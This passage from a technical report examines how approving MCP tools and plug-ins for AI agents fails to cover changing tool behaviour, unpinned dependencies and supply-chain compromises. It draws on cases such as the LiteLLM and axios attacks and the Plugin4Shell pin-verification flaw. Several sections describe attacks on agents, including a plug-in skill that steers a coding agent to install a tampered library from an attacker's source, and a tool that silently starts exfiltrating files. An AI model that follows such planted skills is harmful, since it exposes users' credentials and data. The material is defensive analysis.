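ETDI addresses this by including another digest in the signed definition, computed from the interface contract. The contract is a document, often in the OpenAPI format, that lists the requests a service accepts and the form of its replies. If the ledger server began to require a supplier's bank details with every lookup, its contract and digest would change, and the client would ask for approval again. This is useful for honest providers, whose services may otherwise gradually stop matching their descriptions.

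An unchanged contract does not guarantee that a tool's behaviour is unchanged, because many programs can satisfy the same contract. A ledger server could start sending a copy of each purchase order elsewhere while still accepting the same requests and giving the same replies. The provider also writes the contract and supplies the digest, so a dishonest provider can change the tool and leave both as they were.

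In Bhatt and colleagues' own example, a wallpaper tool at first changes only the desktop picture. Weeks later its provider alters the code behind it, and the tool, still labelled version 1.0, searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds. If the provider leaves the definition and contract unchanged, the signature is still valid, the version and digest still match, and ETDI would accept the tool without prompting the user. Restricting which files the tool can open would help, but this permission limit would work equally well without the digest.

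Another approach is to test what the tool does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, record a trusted tool's replies to a set of test inputs at approval. Before later use, their program sends a secret random selection of the same inputs and compares the replies, ignoring details such as timestamps that normally vary. If a change affects a share *p* of the possible test inputs, and the tool otherwise replies consistently, the chance that *m* independently chosen tests all miss it is:

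`(1 − p)^m`

Thirty tests miss a change that affects one input in ten about 4% of the time, and a change that affects one input in a hundred about 74% of the time. They always miss a change that never appears in a reply, such as the ledger server's secret copying.

In one study, a program checked replacement tools by comparing replies for exact equality. For eight tools whose altered behaviour the test inputs could reveal, it rejected every replacement once it used 64 tests. Two other tools passed every time because none of the test inputs reached their changes. In a trial with an agent, a substituted tool corrupted 15 of 16 tasks without the checks and 9 of 16 with them. The agent's task success rate was the same in both cases, so someone watching only that rate would have missed the corruption.

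For the invoice agent, such tests work better on a fixed lookup than on a payment, because a test call to the bank's server might prepare a real transfer. Even a lookup can return a different answer if a colleague has amended the purchase order, so the firm would need test records that don't change before it could treat a difference as evidence of new code.

### How often definitions change, and whether attackers change them

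No available measurement gives a monthly rate of change for the tool definitions that agents receive. The closest is *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which compared servers' initial tools with those in their latest versions. Developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. These figures cover the whole interval from first version to latest, so they don't show how many approval prompts a user would face in a month. They do suggest that if a client asks for approval after every change, most of its prompts will be about ordinary maintenance.

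Bharti measured changes over a clear time span, but in registry descriptions rather than tool definitions. From 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers, Bharti calculated that 3.3% of servers' descriptions changed within 30 days. Some part of the registry entry changed for 11.9%. Each description summarizes a whole server in at most 100 characters. This summary and the definitions that the server sends to an agent can each change without the other.

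The study is still useful for deciding when to check. Although 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes, Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% that had changed most would have caught about a fifth of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. Most of the servers it would have missed had no earlier changes. Bharti recommends checking whenever a digest changes, with periodic sweeps of the whole registry. The argument for comparing digests applies just as well to a client's own tool list.

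*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers in a registry, but it too could examine only descriptions, package names and addresses. The registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so its history cannot show when a definition changed.

Chen and colleagues measured behaviour instead, repeatedly testing 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different replies even though their version pins had not changed. The sample is small, and a different reply is not evidence of malice, but a digest of a tool's definition would not have detected a change that affected only its replies.

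So far, the publicly documented malicious changes to tool definitions have been demonstrations. Microsoft comes closest to reporting real attacks. It says its scenario reflects techniques "observed in 2026" against enterprise agents, but it names no affected organisation and doesn't say whether any of those cases involved a description that changed after approval. *MCP-38* accepts laboratory demonstrations as enough evidence to include a threat, so its entry on rug pulls doesn't show that one has harmed a user. In August 2025, days after the Cursor flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of it. The malicious update to the email package postmark-mcp reached real users, but it changed the package's code rather than its tool definitions.

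The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. If neither the registry nor the client keeps earlier definitions, an investigator has nothing to compare with the current one. A stored digest would prove that the text had changed but would not reveal the original wording, so a client should keep the approved text as well.

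## Why approval does not reach the dependencies underneath

A firm can pin a server to one version, check every tool definition it sends, and still run code that nobody at the firm has looked at. The ledger server's own code might be a few hundred lines, but it loads database, web and cryptography libraries, and each of those loads others. All of this code runs with the server's privileges, so even a compression library loaded indirectly can open the accounting database.

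### From one line of settings to dozens of packages

The settings for a local server can be very short. An example in Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* contains only the launcher `npx`, a package name and the address of a remote server, with no version at all. Suppose the firm has been more careful with the ledger server:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "ledger": {
      "command": "uvx",
      "args": ["ledger-server@2.1.0"]
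    }
  }
}
```

When the clerk opens a session, the following happens:

1. The host reads the entry and runs `uvx` with the package name and version.
2. The launcher looks in its cache for an environment, which is a private directory holding the server and its packages. If it finds a suitable one, it starts the server from there and skips the remaining steps.
3. If it doesn't, it asks the registry for version 2.1.0 of the package and reads the list of direct dependencies. Publishers usually write this list as ranges, such as "version 4 or later".
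4. For each dependency, the launcher picks a version within the range, normally the newest. It then reads that version's own list and repeats the process until no new names appear. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, it goes back and tries other combinations.
5. It downloads everything, builds a new environment and starts the server.

The "2.1.0" in the settings fixes the choice in step 3 and has no direct effect on step 4. If the clerk's computer builds the environment in March and again in June, the result might look like this:

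| Package | What determines its version | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger server | The firm's settings | 2.1.0 | 2.1.0 |
| Database library | The ledger server's range, "4 or later" | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Cryptography library | The database library's range, "41 or later" | 43.0 | 45.1 |
| Text-encoding library | The new database library's range | Absent | 1.3 |

The last row shows that the list itself can grow. Version 4.6 of the database library needs a package that version 4.2 did not, and the launcher installs it without asking anyone.

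Publishers use version ranges so that two packages can share one copy of a library and users can receive repairs without waiting for every package that depends on the repaired one to publish a new release. But a range also accepts releases that don't exist yet, which no reviewer could have read. Narrowing the range offers limited protection, because whoever publishes a malicious release also chooses its version number and can label it as a small bug fix.

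That weakness affected the JavaScript side of MCP in September 2025, when attackers published malicious versions of 18 widely used packages, including `debug` and `chalk`. According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, the compromised packages were indirect dependencies of MCP's official TypeScript development kit. A developer whose server listed only that kit as a dependency could still have been exposed. Stacklok, which sells software for running MCP servers, found that a significant share of the servers it scanned were at risk.

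Many projects keep a lock file, but it usually sits in the project's source repository, and a launcher may instead build the environment from the version ranges the package declares. A reviewer who reads the whole repository, including the lock file, can therefore see exactly which packages the developers used without knowing which ones will run on the clerk's computer.

### Fifteen sets of packages under one version number

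Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that one MCP server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its settings specified a fixed release and nobody changed them. Corelight, which sells network-monitoring systems, observed this on an administrator's workstation in its own lab. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for handling login tokens, and the MCP development kit itself.

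Every server entry on the workstation specified an exact release tag, package version or commit. One community project also maintained a lock file with digests, but `uvx` ignored it and used the declared dependencies. It therefore selected versions of roughly 60 packages again whenever it rebuilt the environment.

The coding assistant on the workstation started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused an existing environment, but the cache still contained 19 separate builds of one unchanged release, or roughly one new build every two days. Over the same week, the workstation's servers connected to the firewall and ten other management systems, more than 1,600 times in all.

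James Lagermann, the Corelight director who found the changes, also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and the company's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry. Some would do so at every launch, and others only when somebody installed the server or built an image of it (a packaged copy that includes its dependencies). The risk differs because an image doesn't change until the next build. The 23 servers include both kinds, so the total doesn't show how many would change as often as the one on the workstation.

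This is a small study by a company with a commercial interest in the subject. It measured changes closely on one workstation, and the 35 servers were not a random sample. Lagermann told Zorz that every administrator he had talked to used at least one server with the problem, but the article doesn't say how many administrators that was. It also doesn't report that any of the 23 package changes was malicious. They may all have been ordinary updates, and some may have fixed flaws. The study does show that a server's dependencies can change frequently while its version number stays the same, since one example is enough to establish that.

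Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with digests, started the installed program directly instead of through the launcher, and switched off update checks. The five servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and each server's list of installed packages always matched the list from installation day. This was expected, since nothing in the start-up procedure consults a registry, but it shows that the arrangement works in ordinary use. Comparing package lists would not reveal a file edited in place.

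Freezing also preserves old flaws. On the day Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, and some of them were important for security. A firm that freezes a server must therefore decide when to update it.

### How small chances add up

Suppose a server has *n* dependencies, and each has an independent chance *p* of changing in a given week. The chance that at least one of them changes is:

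`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If each of 69 dependencies has a 1% chance of changing in a given week, the chance that at least one changes that week is `1 − 0.99^69`, or about 50%. Over five weeks it rises to about 97%. A reviewer who correctly judges that any single package rarely changes would be badly wrong to assume the same of the set.

The 1% is only an illustration, and Corelight's server changed much faster. A third of its packages changed within five weeks, or about a 7.8% chance per package each week if all were equally likely to change. At that rate, at least one of the 69 packages would change in about 80% of two-day periods and more than 99% of weeks. If the 19 cached builds belonged to the same server, the formula predicts about 15 different sets among them, which is what Corelight found, though such close agreement is probably partly luck.

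Real packages do not change independently, since a project may release several of its libraries on the same day, so a week without any change is more likely than the formula predicts. If all 69 packages always changed together, the weekly chance of a change would be 1%. The formula also counts every kind of change, so it estimates how soon a review becomes outdated, not how soon a harmful change arrives.

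### When a skill chooses what to install

A launcher starts from a list that the server's publisher wrote, but an agent can also install packages during a task because a skill tells it to. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes a demonstration with Claude Code in which the user had enabled a harmless-looking plug-in from an unofficial marketplace. The plug-in contained a skill for managing dependencies. When the user asked the agent to install a common Python library, the skill directed the agent to an attacker-controlled source, which supplied an altered copy. The library loaded without errors, and the example code ran normally.

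The user had approved a plug-in and asked for a well-known library, but nobody had approved the source the library came from. The skill also remained available in later sessions, so it could influence other installations after the user had forgotten about it. Abutbul (2026) published the technical account, *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies*, for Prompt Security, a part of SentinelOne that sells protection for AI tools. The post reports no attack on real users.

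No check compared the library's source and digest with approved ones before installation. A firm can add this check by restricting the package manager to an approved registry and listed digests. The restriction has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit. If the agent can rewrite the lock file, a skill can include an instruction to do so before installing the library.

A careful reviewer might have noticed the problem in this demonstration, because a plug-in's skill is text on the user's machine. A skill written in good faith can be harder to judge. If the invoice plug-in's skill contains the sentence "install a PDF library if none is present", the IT administrator can read it, find nothing wrong, and still not know which library or release the agent will install in June.

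Sometimes no reviewed text mentions the component. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install deprecated MCP servers they know from their training data, and that high-severity flaws in those servers remain unfixed. Fetching the newest release doesn't help, since an abandoned server's newest release still has the flaw. A list of permitted servers, enforced outside the model, would stop the installation.

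Even when the publisher of a plug-in or server is honest, the user depends on how well that publisher protects its own systems. Red Hat (2026) warns maintainers of Claude Code plug-ins that a compromise anywhere in their pipeline reaches every machine that installs or updates the plug-in. The user depends in the same way on the publisher of every library the plug-in or server uses.

### The compromises of LiteLLM

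LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to more than a hundred language models. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, one of which reached a developer's computer through an MCP server.

The attack began in the tools that LiteLLM used to build its releases. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces it to 19 March, when attackers changed the version tags of an add-on for Trivy, a security scanner, to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning its version. On 24 March, the compromised software stole the token used to publish LiteLLM on PyPI. Snyk sells tools for checking dependencies, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also gives Trivy as the likely origin.

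The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. Both versions contained code to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them to an outside address.

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how a developer's machine was infected. FutureSearch had a local MCP server that it had mostly stopped using, and the server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version. When Cursor started the server, `uvx` fetched the newest LiteLLM release, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. The release included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious code could run even if the server never called LiteLLM. The developer probably noticed only because a mistake in that code made it start copies of itself until the machine froze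 with about 11,000 processes running.

The infection required no change to the FutureSearch server's code or tool definitions, so checking them would not have revealed it. A lock file with digests would have prevented the infection if the launcher had used it, because the malicious release was not the one listed in the file.

The sources disagree about how long the exposure lasted and how many downloads occurred. LiteLLM says it lasted about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the best available because it operates the registry. Its download count does not measure how many people or companies were infected, and many of the downloads may come from automated builds.

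PyPI also used the incident to estimate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the latest one. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute, and the malicious versions had roughly 780 downloads a minute during the attack. The estimate assumes that demand was average during the attack, but even a rough figure near half is high for a library that handles access to paid services. FutureSearch separately calculated that 88% of the packages that depend on LiteLLM were unprotected.

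The supply chain attack on LiteLLM did not affect people who used its official container image, because LiteLLM pins that image's dependencies. Other users had a harder time learning of the attack than they should have. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records in a 13:03 UTC update that someone using the owner's account had closed the public report of the problem as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. A user who visited the project's page for advice could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

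LiteLLM rebuilt its release system afterwards, with isolated environments and signed container images. On 21 October 2026, that system itself, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that somebody had accidentally put in a public repository in May. LiteLLM noticed the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key. The attackers used the key to obtain access tokens for the organisation's owner and two engineers, redirected the release process to their own copy of the code, and used two of the stolen identities to start and approve the release.

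LiteLLM normally requires approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office. It had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, though Wang notes that attackers with the owner's token could have removed the rule themselves. The malicious version was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. Checking for a valid signature would not have protected anyone who installed an image of the malicious version, since LiteLLM's own system had signed it. A lock file that listed an earlier version would have, because those versions were safe.

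A similar attack on the JavaScript registry npm involved `axios`, a library for making web requests that has over 100 million downloads a week. Google Cloud reports that attackers deceived a maintainer, took over their account and published new versions of the library. The harmful code was in a dependency of those versions. The malicious versions were gone from npm within three hours, but the update had reportedly spread to several of the tens of thousands of packages that depend on `axios`.

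### When an approval can extend downward

As with any component, approval of the ledger server can cover its dependencies only if the packages that run are identical to those reviewed, or if the approver knowingly accepted everything the launcher could choose. The issue does not arise for a server with no dependencies.

A lock file can meet the first condition if it lists every direct and transitive package with a digest. According to PyPI, the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce such a file, because it records names and versions without digests. The launcher also has to install from the lock file and refuse anything else, which is where the community server in Corelight's lab failed. The lock file covers only packages, not the Python program itself, the operating system's libraries or anything the server downloads after it starts.

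A lock file shows which packages will run, but not whether anyone has read them. A firm won't read 69 packages line by line to approve a tool that looks up purchase orders. It is more likely to read the server's own code, check the list for known flaws, and accept the remaining packages on their reputation. This is weaker than a full review, but it covers a definite list, and the firm can see when that list changes. A bill of materials can record the same list for later checks.

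A dependency policy meets the second condition if the approver understands what it permits. The firm could allow any package version from an approved registry that has no known serious flaw and has been public for at least three days. PyPI recommends such a waiting period, which it calls a dependency cooldown, and gives three days as an example. That delay would have excluded all three malicious LiteLLM releases and the malicious `axios` versions, because the registries blocked or removed them within hours.

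A waiting period works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. For LiteLLM in March, PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Malicious code that did nothing noticeable for four days could pass a three-day wait. The delay also holds back urgent repairs, so PyPI advises combining it with a scan for known flaws. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, ignore the waiting period for security updates by default. Under such a policy, the approver accepts that the ledger server will sometimes run code that nobody at the firm has examined. That may be reasonable for looking up purchase orders but too risky for preparing bank transfers.

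Removing a dependency is the most reliable approach where it is practical. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including the Python library of Mistral, an AI company. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and never loads Mistral's library. It still needs a general web library, `httpx`, to send them. If each dependency has a 1% chance of changing in a given week, as assumed earlier, a server with 10 dependencies has about a 10% chance of at least one change that week, compared with 50% for a server with 69. But a developer who replaces a well-tested cryptography library with homemade code will probably make the server less safe.

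FutureSearch instead moved its MCP server to its own computers. Users no longer install the server or its packages, so a malicious release can't run on their machines that way. The server still has dependencies, but FutureSearch now chooses and updates them where users can't see.

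## What version pinning fixes and what it leaves open

If the firm keeps the ledger server on its own machine, it can choose how precisely its settings specify what the launcher fetches. A version pin is an instruction to use only one stated version, commit or digest. People also use "pinned" loosely for anything from a version number in a settings file to a complete list of digests. Which of these the firm has determines who can still change what runs.

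### Seven ways to specify the ledger server

The table runs from the loosest instruction to the strictest.

| What the firm specifies | What stays the same | Who can still change what runs |
|---|---|---|
| "Latest", or no version | The package name | Anyone who can publish the package |
| A range, such as "2.1 or later, below 3" | The name and the first digit of the version | The same people, if they choose a number inside the range |
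| A tag in the source repository, such as "v2.1.0" | A label | Anyone who can move tags in that repository |
| A version number in a registry | The label, and the files if the registry forbids replacing them | The registry's operator, and the publishers of every dependency |
| A commit | The source files that the developers recorded | The publishers of any dependency stored elsewhere |
| A digest of the package file | Every byte of that file | The publishers of every dependency |
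| A lock file with digests | Every package on the list | Anyone who can edit the lock file, and the operator of anything the server downloads after it starts |

The first two rows aren't really pins, and a branch name such as `main` is no better than "latest". Red Hat warns that a project that refers to a shared build step by branch runs whatever is on that branch at the time. A tag is less fixed than the npm or PyPI version number it resembles, because a repository's owner can usually move a tag, while npm and PyPI don't let a publisher replace a file once it is public. The attack on Trivy, which led to the first LiteLLM compromise, depended on moved tags.

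The version string in a Claude Code plug-in controls when users receive an update but doesn't identify the plug-in's files. According to Anthropic, if a publisher sets a version string, users receive an update only when the string changes. If the publisher leaves it out, Claude Code uses the commit hash instead. If a publisher edits a plug-in but leaves the version at "2.1.0", people who installed it before the edit and people who install it afterward can run different files under the same version number.

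A commit hash identifies the files, because Git computes it from them, but it doesn't establish who wrote them. Issue *#322* of the security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a warning by Aiden Vaines about shared build steps on GitHub. A hash written after a repository's name may belong to a fork, a copy of the repository under somebody else's account. A reviewer who sees a familiar name and a new hash may assume that the maintainers wrote the new code. The missing check is whether the commit belongs to the named repository's own history. GitHub plans to let projects lock all direct and transitive dependencies of their build steps, which would move them from the fifth row of the table to something close to the last.

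### The check that four coding agents left out

A pin specifies which commit the client requests, but the client can't be sure which commit it received until it examines the files.

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the commit that a marketplace had pinned but never verified that it was the one on the disk. Somebody who controlled a plug-in's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the reviewed version. AIR says the attack requires no click from the user. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that automatic updating has to be on.

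A marketplace pins a commit mainly to protect users from later changes by the plug-in's owner, or by someone who has stolen the owner's account. Those were the people who could get around the pin, even if the marketplace's reviewers had done everything correctly.

The repair adds a comparison between fetching the plug-in and loading it:

```text
fetch the files for the pinned commit
find out which commit the files on disk belong to
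if it is not the pinned commit, stop
load the plug-in
```

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix. The comparison has to come before the agent loads the plug-in's hooks, because they can run as soon as they are loaded.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages and found this position on 27 September:

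| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported, and none in its public list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line program, changes to a repository's branches did not affect a pinned installation. Users of a product that hasn't been fixed can only restrict who may add plug-in sources and check who controls each repository.

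AIR has a commercial interest in the finding. It sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and its report states that companies using them were unaffected. However, OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0 also supports the finding, as it includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". AIR's figure of "millions" refers to vulnerable agents, not attacks. AIR also argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem because the agent uses the pin to fetch the files. That is right for marketplaces that point to the author's repository. A marketplace that stored its own copy of the reviewed files would prevent the author from substituting others, but its users would have to trust the marketplace's operator instead.

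The repairs were hard to notice. None of the nine release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentions the pin check, so a firm that updates only when the notes mention security would have had no reason to install that version. Digital Matters also found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four companies. A scanner that relies on CVE numbers to find outdated software would therefore miss an old copy of Claude Code with this flaw.

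### What *Pinning Is Futile* measured

Even a client that verifies its pins protects only the components those pins cover. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) measured how little pins can cover. They sampled 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects that use npm, reconstructed each one's dependencies at five dates over a year, then did the same with every direct dependency pinned to a single version. Both times, they counted the version ranges left anywhere among the dependencies, because any of these ranges could automatically let in a malicious release.

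Pinning reduced the median number of ranges only from 65 to 60. The typical GitHub project in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and a developer who pins the 11 has no say over the ranges that other publishers wrote for the rest. The researchers' statistical model estimates the effect like this:

`change in ln(ranges + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(packages)`

The first term is the benefit of pinning, and the second offsets more of that benefit as the project grows. With 69 packages, pinning removes about 15% of the ranges. The two terms cancel at about 500 packages (498 in the paper), and above that size pinning leaves a project with more ranges than before. About a quarter of the GitHub projects were that large.

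The reversal comes from how npm handles conflicting version requirements. Suppose a server uses a database library and a reporting library, and both need the same date library. If the developer accepts version ranges, npm can usually find one version of the date library that suits both. If the developer pins the database library to an old release that needs an older date library, npm installs two versions of the date library, and each may bring in further packages with version ranges of their own. Most other package managers must choose one version of each package. He and colleagues expect pinning to have a small benefit with those managers too, without the reversal, but they expect developers to have more conflicts to resolve. This outcome is more likely for the ledger server because it is written in Python.

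The result concerns only pins on direct dependencies, so it is narrower than the title. He and colleagues recommend that anyone running an application freeze all its dependencies, direct and indirect, with a lock file, as 44% of the GitHub projects did. But npm's ordinary lock file doesn't pass the publisher's version choices on to people who install the package, and neither did the one that `uvx` ignored in Corelight's lab.

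The researchers also simulated what would happen if packages could pass those choices on. They modelled attacks on the 1,000 npm packages whose compromise would affect the most downloads. Without any defence, an average attack reached 1.93% of all npm downloads. If the maintainers of 100 well-placed packages pinned their direct dependencies and checked every update, the average fell by 30%. If those packages could also impose their complete list of versions on everyone who installed them, the average fell by about 76%. The simulated maintainers review each update immediately and never miss a malicious one, so real ones would achieve less. Still, the results suggest that pinning and reviewing updates in a few well-placed packages could protect far more people than pinning in the same number of ordinary projects.

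### How pinned code ages

Pinning a dependency also blocks fixes to it. In the same study, projects with pinned direct dependencies averaged 2.70 dependencies with known flaws and 8.78 outdated direct dependencies, compared with 2.13 and 5.96 for projects without pins. For this comparison, He and colleagues assumed that nobody changed the pins all year, so a team that updates regularly would do better.

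A frozen server can become more dangerous without any of its files changing. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) examined flaws in npm packages and found that about 83% had a fix available before they became public. When a flaw is published, users who have kept up to date are often already safe, but the frozen server still has the flaw and anyone can read about it. The same study notes that maintainers often release security fixes without labelling them, as Anthropic did with Claude Code 2.1.179. A firm that waits to hear of a security fix before updating the ledger server may therefore wait too long.

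A pin also preserves any flaw the component had when it was reviewed. If the firm had generated its lock file during the hours in March when PyPI offered the malicious LiteLLM release, the file would have recorded that release's digest. Any cache that still held the release would have supplied it, and the digest would have matched every time. Some later checks wouldn't have helped either. One version of pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, checks a release's publication record only when it first selects that release, so it accepts a version already in the lock file without rechecking it.

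### Waiting before taking a new release

PyPI recommends waiting before installing a new release, which reduces the risk of a malicious update while still allowing updates. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Willison supports William Woodruff's argument that such delays help because people usually spot a compromised release of a popular package quickly.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used a maintainer's stolen account or publishing token. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases of 15 packages, and a strict one-day delay on new releases would have kept out 36 of them.

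These were documented attacks, and investigators are more likely to document an attack that somebody detected. In an earlier study that He and colleagues cite, malicious packages remained available for a mean of 209 days. A few very long cases can dominate a mean, and the earlier study wasn't limited to stolen accounts. But an average that long is a good reason not to treat 36 out of 41 as the success rate against every kind of attack. The rate probably applies better to a popular package that many people watch than to an obscure MCP server with a handful of users.

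Some writers object to waiting at all. The pseudonymous blogger insanitybit (2025) points out that a delay holds back fixes. Sonatype, which sells software for managing dependencies, says in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that malware can stay dormant until the delay ends. Datadog, another vendor, adds that no waiting period will stop a package with an accidental flaw.

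These points are correct, but none is a reason to install a release in its first hours. An exception for security updates, like Dependabot's, mostly resolves the objection about delayed fixes. Detection also doesn't depend entirely on other users installing the release first, because the delay gives automated scanners time to work. According to tl;dr sec, GitHub scans every package published to npm, more than 30,000 a day.

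Few projects have adopted a delay so far. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing updates. By the end of April 2026, ten months after Dependabot's delay feature became generally available and a month after the axios attack, 135 of 1,462 projects had adopted it at some point. Most projects that kept it chose a single general delay, and about two thirds of these set it to seven days. In Santos-Grueiro's sample, a strict seven-day delay caught only five more malicious releases than a strict one-day delay, so most of the benefit came from the first day.

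A delay needs checking just as a pin does. One project in Tanaka and colleagues' data had written `default` instead of `default-days` in its Dependabot configuration, so the setting had no effect. Newer versions of pnpm wait a day by default but accept a younger release if nothing older fits the request. The delay is strict only for users who set it themselves. It should also run from when the registry received the file, since the date on a commit comes from its author's computer.

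### Updating as a decision to review again

Once the waiting period ends, the firm has a candidate release that nobody there has examined. It doesn't have to repeat the March review in full. If it kept the approved files, it can review only what has changed:

1. Build the new version in an isolated environment without access to the accounting database, and generate its lock file.
2. Compare the two lock files. A package that was absent before is a new component and needs a review of its own.
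3. For each package that changed, compare the files that the registry distributes. The source repository may not match them, as with the malicious LiteLLM releases in March.
4. Start both versions and compare the tool definitions they send.
5. Save the new lock file as the approved one, and keep the old one in case the firm needs to go back.

The malicious versions of axios show why the second step matters. According to tl;dr sec, the attackers added a single line to the package's list of dependencies. A reviewer who read only the changes to axios would have seen one unfamiliar name and no harmful code. The lock file would have listed that name as a new package, and the registry would have shown that the package was minutes old.

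Reviewing only the changes between versions relies on the first review having been thorough. If the reviewer missed something in March, it won't appear in the comparison in June, and a small change can activate old code that was previously unused. A full review every year or so would help with both problems, but few firms will read dozens of packages even once.

The firm also needs to decide what prompts a review. Obvious triggers include a new package, a changed tool definition or a published flaw in something on the list, all of which software can detect. Santos-Grueiro tested another trigger, a pnpm setting that blocks a release if its publication record is weaker than an earlier one's. That record can include provenance, a signed account of how the project's automated build system made the release. Provenance is often missing when somebody uploads a file by hand with a stolen token.

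With this setting on, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install at their latest version, as did 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. Fourteen of the 16 failures came from a single security fix, version 6.3.1 of the `semver` package, which a maintainer had published by hand. The check also offered limited protection against attacks. In a census of npm malware, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had an earlier record strong enough for the check to detect a drop. The check flagged 17 malicious releases in the reconstructed attacks, but the attackers had enough access to get 15 of them through by adding the missing evidence. A check of this kind would probably not have helped with LiteLLM's October release either, because LiteLLM's own system built and signed it.

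Santos-Grueiro treats an alert as a change for a person to review. That seems right, but people will review only so many alerts. A stricter rule that alerts whenever the full signing identity changes flagged 75.8% of the packages with at least two releases signed in this way. In most of these cases, the certificate named a different branch or tag.

The evidence on how people respond to repeated requests comes mainly from programs that propose updates to developers. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which projects that received automated proposals updated 1.6 times as often as others but accepted only about a third of the proposals. They also cite a study of another such program, in which a large share of notifications took up attention without a matching benefit. In a separate study, third-party automation accepted about 8% of Dependabot's proposals. None of these studies involved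 a clerk answering an agent's prompts. But developers usually understand what a dependency is, and if they ignore most proposals, a clerk is unlikely to read an agent's prompts more carefully.

If the ledger server's packages changed as often as those on the server in Corelight's lab, a clerk asked to approve every new set would get a prompt about every two and a half days. Accepting each one without reading it would protect the firm no more than automatic updates, and the firm's records would show reviews that never took place. It would be better to send the IT administrator one comparison a month, with an immediate alert only for a published flaw or an unexpected change to something the firm had frozen.

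### Three update policies for the ledger server

The firm could freeze the server with a lock file, let the launcher fetch new releases automatically, or update automatically after a seven-day delay. They compare as follows:

| Event | Frozen | Automatic | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registry removes a malicious release after three hours | Never installed | Installed if the launcher rebuilds in those hours | Never installed |
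| A malicious release goes unnoticed for a month | Installed only if the firm updates that month | Installed at the next rebuild | Installed after a week |
| A fix for an accidental flaw comes out | Missing until the firm updates | Installed at the next rebuild | A week late, unless the firm makes an exception |
| The approved version was malicious from the start | Stays | Stays until a clean release replaces it | Stays until a clean release is a week old |
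| A developer changes amounts from euros to cents | No effect until the firm updates | Arrives unannounced | Arrives unannounced, a week later |

The risk in the first row is smaller than it may appear. If the launcher rebuilds the server once every two days at a random moment, there is about a 6% chance that a rebuild falls within the three hours a malicious release is available. By that estimate, FutureSearch's developer was unlucky. But every computer faces that chance with every such release, and a single hit may expose the whole accounting database. If a release stays up for a week, a rebuild during that time is practically certain.

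The case in the last row involves no attacker, and it may be the most likely to cost the firm money. A delay doesn't help when a legitimate change breaks the firm's matching rules, because users elsewhere have no reason to report the change. The firm would have to test the new release with its own invoices before using it.

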